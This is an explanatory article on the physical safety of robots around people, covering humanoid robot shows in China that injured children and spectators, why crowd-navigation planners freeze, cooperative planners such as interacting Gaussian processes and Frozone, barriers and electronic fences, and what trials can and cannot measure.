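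The camera was not safety-rated, meaning nobody had certified it as reliable enough to protect people. The robot could use it to steer around a child, but it could not count as a safety device. In the underpass, a different robot detected several objects, including the black cylinder that a cleaning-machine standard uses as an obstacle, and stopped in time. Both robots stopped immediately when someone pressed the emergency button. These results are useful, but stopping for a cylinder doesn't show that a robot would stop in time for a child who crouches down, changes direction or runs back for a dropped toy.

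### A kick in Urumqi and a kick in Xiangyang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was performing martial arts and hit him with a spinning kick, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. The boy squatted down in pain. Many children were watching from close by, and there was no solid barrier.

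The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and that the boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) gives the G1's weight as about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), so he was lucky not to be hurt more badly.

Nobody has established why the kick hit him. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026) reports his parents' statement that staff were controlling the robot and that it was not acting autonomously. RT is a Russian state outlet, and it reports only the parents' side. If the parents are right, the boy was hurt because someone ordered a kick while he was within reach, and the robot may have done what its operator commanded.

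An earlier kick, at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, is better documented. It happened on 12 November 2025 but became widely known only in August 2026. 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives the most detailed account. A kindergarten group was standing around a Unitree humanoid at about 10.15 in the morning. A five-year-old girl's mother, who has watched the museum's video several times, says a staff member steered the robot towards the children. It took two more steps, lifted a leg and spun round. Its foot hit her daughter, who had been standing still, in the mouth.

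The kick knocked out one front tooth and loosened another, which also came out. Two more fell out during treatment because her gums were damaged. She needed stitches in her lip and had received five laser treatments for the scar by the following August. Her mother said she had become withdrawn and reluctant to go outside.

The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly. It described the session as a rehearsal, not a public show. The family replied that there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody guarding the children. They also asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records and the robot's logs, but had received none by late August.

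The operator's employer then settled with the family, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The museum has continued its robot shows, with dances and simple hand gestures.

The museum's explanation is fairly credible, because the museum is blaming someone who worked in its own building. The operator made the mistake, but whoever let a group of five-year-olds stand around a kicking robot during a rehearsal made the injury possible. A fence would have protected the girl whether the cause was a careless operator or a software fault.

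Three reports describe similar accidents. Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) describes one in Linyi, Beijing Daily's *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当* (2026) describes one in Hunan province, and People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) describes the two in Wuhan and Chaozhou.

| Accident | Who was hurt | What the robot was doing | Separation from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaozhou restaurant, March 2024 | A running child under four, cut above the eye | Delivering food | None reported |
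| Linyi shopping centre, March 2026 | A boy hit by a robot's leg | Performing a martial arts routine | Warning tape, which he had crossed |
| Outside a robot shop in Wuhan, June 2026 | A girl of two, hit on the forehead | Moving under another child's control, according to her family | None; the shop promised a fence |
| Shopping centre in Hunan, about September 2026 | A mother, cut on the nose while shielding her daughter of four | Dancing, then walking towards the audience and falling | No solid barrier |

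A court held the Chaozhou restaurant responsible for half of the child's losses because the restaurant couldn't show that it had done enough to protect customers. The court also found that the guardian had not supervised the child properly.

These reports show that children get close to machines that may have no way to detect them. They show very little about social misreading, because none contains evidence that a robot misjudged what someone felt or intended.

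### Robots with nothing to trigger a stop

A robot performing a fixed routine follows a stored sequence of movements. Its balance controller adjusts the joints to keep it upright, but the routine may run without using a camera or any other sensor that could detect a child. In that case, the robot can't take a default action when a situation is unclear, because none of its software assesses the situation.

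The Linyi accident seems to fit this description. Staff had put up tape and repeatedly asked people to keep back, but children crossed it to touch the robots. Someone at the rental company told reporters that once a robot receives a command, it can't stop the performance in time.

A robot's obstacle sensors may be off while it is moving. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a staff member pressed "forward" instead of "reverse" and drove a robot into a glass panel. A piece of the glass cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer said that the robot's face cover had been open, which switched off its obstacle sensors, and that the operator failed to stop it in time.

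An operator with a stop button is a weak safeguard against a kick. Even an alert person needs a substantial part of a second to see a child step forward and press the button, and the kick may have hit the child by then. The robot also has to put its foot down before it can stand still. Operators may also have very little training. A former robot rental worker told Yicai that people can learn to operate common models in an hour or two and need no licence.

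Designers could place a laser scanner round the stage to trigger a stop, but a running child can cover more than 3 metres before a humanoid stops. The scanned area would therefore take up about as much floor as a barrier set well back, and the barrier would still work if the scanner broke.

An audience behind tape needs even more room, because tape won't stop a robot that walks off course. Suppose a humanoid of average height leaves its path at 1 metre per second. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press stop, and the robot takes another 1.1 seconds to come to rest. It could travel 2.6 metres, then topple forwards and reach another 1.6, so the front row would have to sit at least 4.2 metres back. These times are illustrative, but a metre or two behind a strip of tape is too little. A solid fence that the robot can't push over or fall across could stand closer.

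A visitor to a Beijing shopping centre pressed the wrong buttons on a controller and made a robot dog leap forward. Children standing against the fence round its enclosure jumped back in fright, but the fence kept the dog away from them and none was hurt. Beijing Daily found that other venues used only tape, or relied on staff to tell people to keep their distance.

Zhou Di, an engineer and government technology adviser, told Yicai that people in a crowd easily block a robot's sensors and that children run about unpredictably, so organisers shouldn't rely on the robot to detect danger. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on the robot interpreting its audience correctly: solid barriers for any show with kicks or swinging arms, limits on the force and range of the robot's movements, and an emergency stop within easy reach.

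Organisers who want children to touch the robot can't keep it behind a fence. They could instead remove kicks and jumps from the movements available during that part of the show, so that no mistake with the remote control could trigger one. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff ban large, fast movements when the robot is interacting with children, but that such precautions depend entirely on each operator's discipline. Software could enforce the ban more reliably than staff can.

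### Why robots freeze in crowds

Robots that do watch the people around them can have the opposite problem and stop moving altogether in a crowd. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem. A planner predicts where each person will walk and looks for a route that avoids them all. Predictions further ahead are less certain, so the area each person might occupy grows until these areas cover every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth the uncertainty explosion.

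Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide wants to pass between two people who are walking towards it with a 2-metre gap between them. The planner allows each of them to drift sideways by 0.2 metres for every second it looks ahead. After t seconds, the gap that is sure to be free is:

free gap = 2 − 2 × 0.2 × t = 2 − 0.4t

This gap is wide enough for the robot when the planner predicts up to 3.5 seconds ahead, but it disappears when the planner predicts 5 seconds ahead. The two people may in fact walk straight on and leave plenty of room, but by then others have taken their place, and the planner again finds no safe route 5 seconds ahead. The robot could stay where it is until the crowd thins out.

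A robot that looks less far ahead can still find a gap, but it may then enter a space it can't get out of. Better predictions also help, though they don't solve the problem in a dense crowd. If people are standing 40 centimetres apart, a 60-centimetre robot can't pass between them however accurately it predicts their movements. A person gets through because one neighbour turns a shoulder and another steps aside. A planner that treats everyone's path as fixed can't use space that will appear only once the robot starts to move.

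### Planners that expect people to make room

Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's path together, including its own. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, begins with a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot. It then gives less weight to combinations in which any two of them come too close. At each moment, a pair separated by distance d multiplies the weight of the whole combination by:

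1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly people avoid each other, and h sets the distance at which they start to do so. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 metres, a pair 1 metre apart multiplies a combination's weight by 0.87, and a pair 20 centimetres apart multiplies it by 0.09. In the most likely combinations, everyone gives way a little. The robot follows its own path in the best combination and recalculates as people move.

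*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria, comparing several planners with people steering the robot by remote control. The best planner expected people to cooperate and allowed for their having several possible destinations. It did about as well as the human operators at close to one person per square metre. A planner that predicted people's movements without expecting cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

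In the cafeteria experiment, the non-cooperative planner was slower and more dangerous, despite its cautious design. This may be because such a planner has to choose among bad routes when it finds no safe one, and people find it hard to predict a robot that stops and swerves. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a more cautious planner makes a crowd safer, although the people there were mostly students who could see the robot and step aside.

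Later planners learned such habits from data. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) replaces the handwritten formula with a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. The software in *Frozone*, by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), instead predicts where people will walk, marks the zone where the robot is likely to freeze or get in their way, and steers around it. It limits the robot's turns so that the sensors don't lose sight of the people nearby. The group reports that this reduced freezing in difficult indoor scenarios by more than 80% compared with earlier methods.

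Street trials give a more realistic picture. Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, ran Qolo, the same device as in the crash tests, in more than 110 trials through natural crowds that ranged from sparse to almost one person per square metre. The robot's controller continuously steered around people and could respond after a contact. In the densest crowds, its score for time to goal fell by about 10%, but its other measures of efficiency held up. The robot performed comparably when it drove autonomously and when it shared control with a human rider. The group still recommends adding a planner with a wider view, because a controller that only reacts can steer into a dead end.

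A robot that relies on people to make room has to predict their intentions, and it can be wrong. A blind person may not know the robot is there, a toddler may stand and stare at it, and someone in a wheelchair may have nowhere to go. Others may refuse to give way, as some people did in the doorway experiments by Thomas. The robot should therefore advance slowly enough to stop if the person doesn't move, and should then assume that they won't. Otherwise a planner designed to prevent needless freezing will push into the people least able to get out of its way.

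Reducing freezing is also a drawback when the robot has a good reason to stop. If someone in the crowd has fallen, a planner designed to avoid freezing may steer the robot smoothly past them. Trials of Frozone and similar methods measured how well a robot moves among people who are all walking somewhere. None tested whether the robot could tell an ordinary gap in the crowd from one left by people backing away from a fight.

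### The spectator in Chengdu

In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show at a shopping centre in Chengdu and walked into the audience. According to 中国新闻周刊, an older person in the front row couldn't get out of the way, and the robot knocked them over. Doctors diagnosed bruising. There was no physical barrier.

OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, an AI-generated summary, calls the incident a malfunction, which doesn't explain what failed. The robot may have lost track of its position, an operator may have sent it the wrong way, or its feet may have slipped a little at every step of the routine. A crowd planner would have helped only if it had been running and able to override the routine.

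An electronic fence, a boundary set in the robot's software that it cannot cross, could also have kept the robot on the stage. A pilot scheme for robot shows in Beijing uses one at fixed venues. But the fence works only if the robot can locate itself accurately, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* notes that people in a dense crowd may hide all the landmarks a robot uses to do this. If the robot wrongly calculates that it is still in the middle of the stage, it won't stop at the edge. The robot could guard against this by stopping whenever its position estimate becomes too uncertain, although a physical barrier would be simpler and would also protect people if the software crashed.

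These accidents are not enough to work out how dangerous such shows are, because nobody publishes a count of all shows and injuries. In the first week of October 2026, one rental platform supplied nearly 1,000 robots for almost 200 shows in China, and families with children made up more than 80% of the audience. Most shows evidently pass without a reported injury, but a child's bruise may never appear in the news.

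### What testers can measure

Trials in crowds can record four kinds of harm or inconvenience that matter for default actions.

| Measure | How testers can record it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Force sensors in the robot's cover, and video | People who fall while dodging |
| Needless stops | Reviewers judge from video whether anyone was in danger | Whether an accident would have followed without the stop |
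| Time blocked | Number of people delayed, multiplied by the seconds each one loses | One person who can't get round at all |
| Fear | Ratings, how far people back away, whether children cry | People who avoid the robot altogether |

Contacts are the easiest to count, but serious ones are too rare to measure in a short trial. Even if a robot touched nobody in 488 runs, testers could be 95% confident only that its contact rate was below about 0.6% per run. With 110 runs, the limit would be 2.7%. A robot that makes hundreds of trips a day could stay within either limit and still bump into several people a week.

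Needless stops are hard to identify because a stop that prevented a collision can look the same as one that didn't. Testers can replay the scene in a simulation without the stop and check whether the robot would have hit anyone. The result is only a guess, because the simulated people can't react to the robot's new movement. It is most reliable for people who never saw the robot.

When a robot freezes, the average delay can seem trivial even though some people wait much longer. Suppose a robot stops in a corridor for 30 seconds. Twelve people walk round it and lose 2 seconds each, but a wheelchair user has to wait the full 30. The average delay is only about 4 seconds. Testers should therefore report the longest delay as well as the average, and include people who use wheelchairs, walking frames and pushchairs in their tests.

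A test that counts only physical contact would miss fear. Neither the robot dog in Beijing nor the humanoid that frightened a woman in Macau touched anyone. Adults can rate how safe they felt on a seven-point scale, but a three-year-old can't, so observers can record whether the child steps back, hides behind a parent or refuses to pass. They should record this before a parent steps in, because a hug may quickly remove the signs of fear.

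Improving one of these measures can worsen another, so testers should publish all four results together, preferably with the trigger settings that produced them. A care home and a railway station can then choose different trade-offs.

### What testers can't stage

Ethics rules prevent researchers from starting a real fight beside a child or panicking a crowd, and they restrict even harmless studies with children. Parents normally have to consent, and the child should be free to leave. The most frightened children are likely to leave first, so the remaining data come mostly from children who like the robot.

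Warnings before a study change the results too. The children who played with Shelly knew that it would hide if they hit it, but a child who meets an unfamiliar robot in a shopping centre hasn't been told how it will react. In street trials, a researcher usually walks near the robot with a stop button, which protects the public but also prevents some of the mistakes that an unsupervised robot would make.

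Testers can make up for some of the missing evidence by using dummies for collisions and having padded adults fall over in front of the robot. Actors can cling to its arm or pretend to fight, with a signal to end the scene. Recordings of ordinary play from willing families would show how often the robot mistakes play for an attack, but not how often it misses a real attack.

When researchers depend on real incidents, companies usually hold the useful evidence. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted by People's Daily, points out that injured people may be able to film what a robot did but can rarely get the data that explain why. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in September 2026 lets people ask a court to collect evidence they can't get themselves.

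People learn about dangerous robots slowly when they rely on lawsuits. The kick in Xiangyang took nine months to attract wide attention, and meanwhile other robots hit people in Chengdu, Linyi and Urumqi. If a rule had required operators to send video, commands and sensor records to an independent investigator within days of an injury, other venues could have moved their audiences back much sooner.
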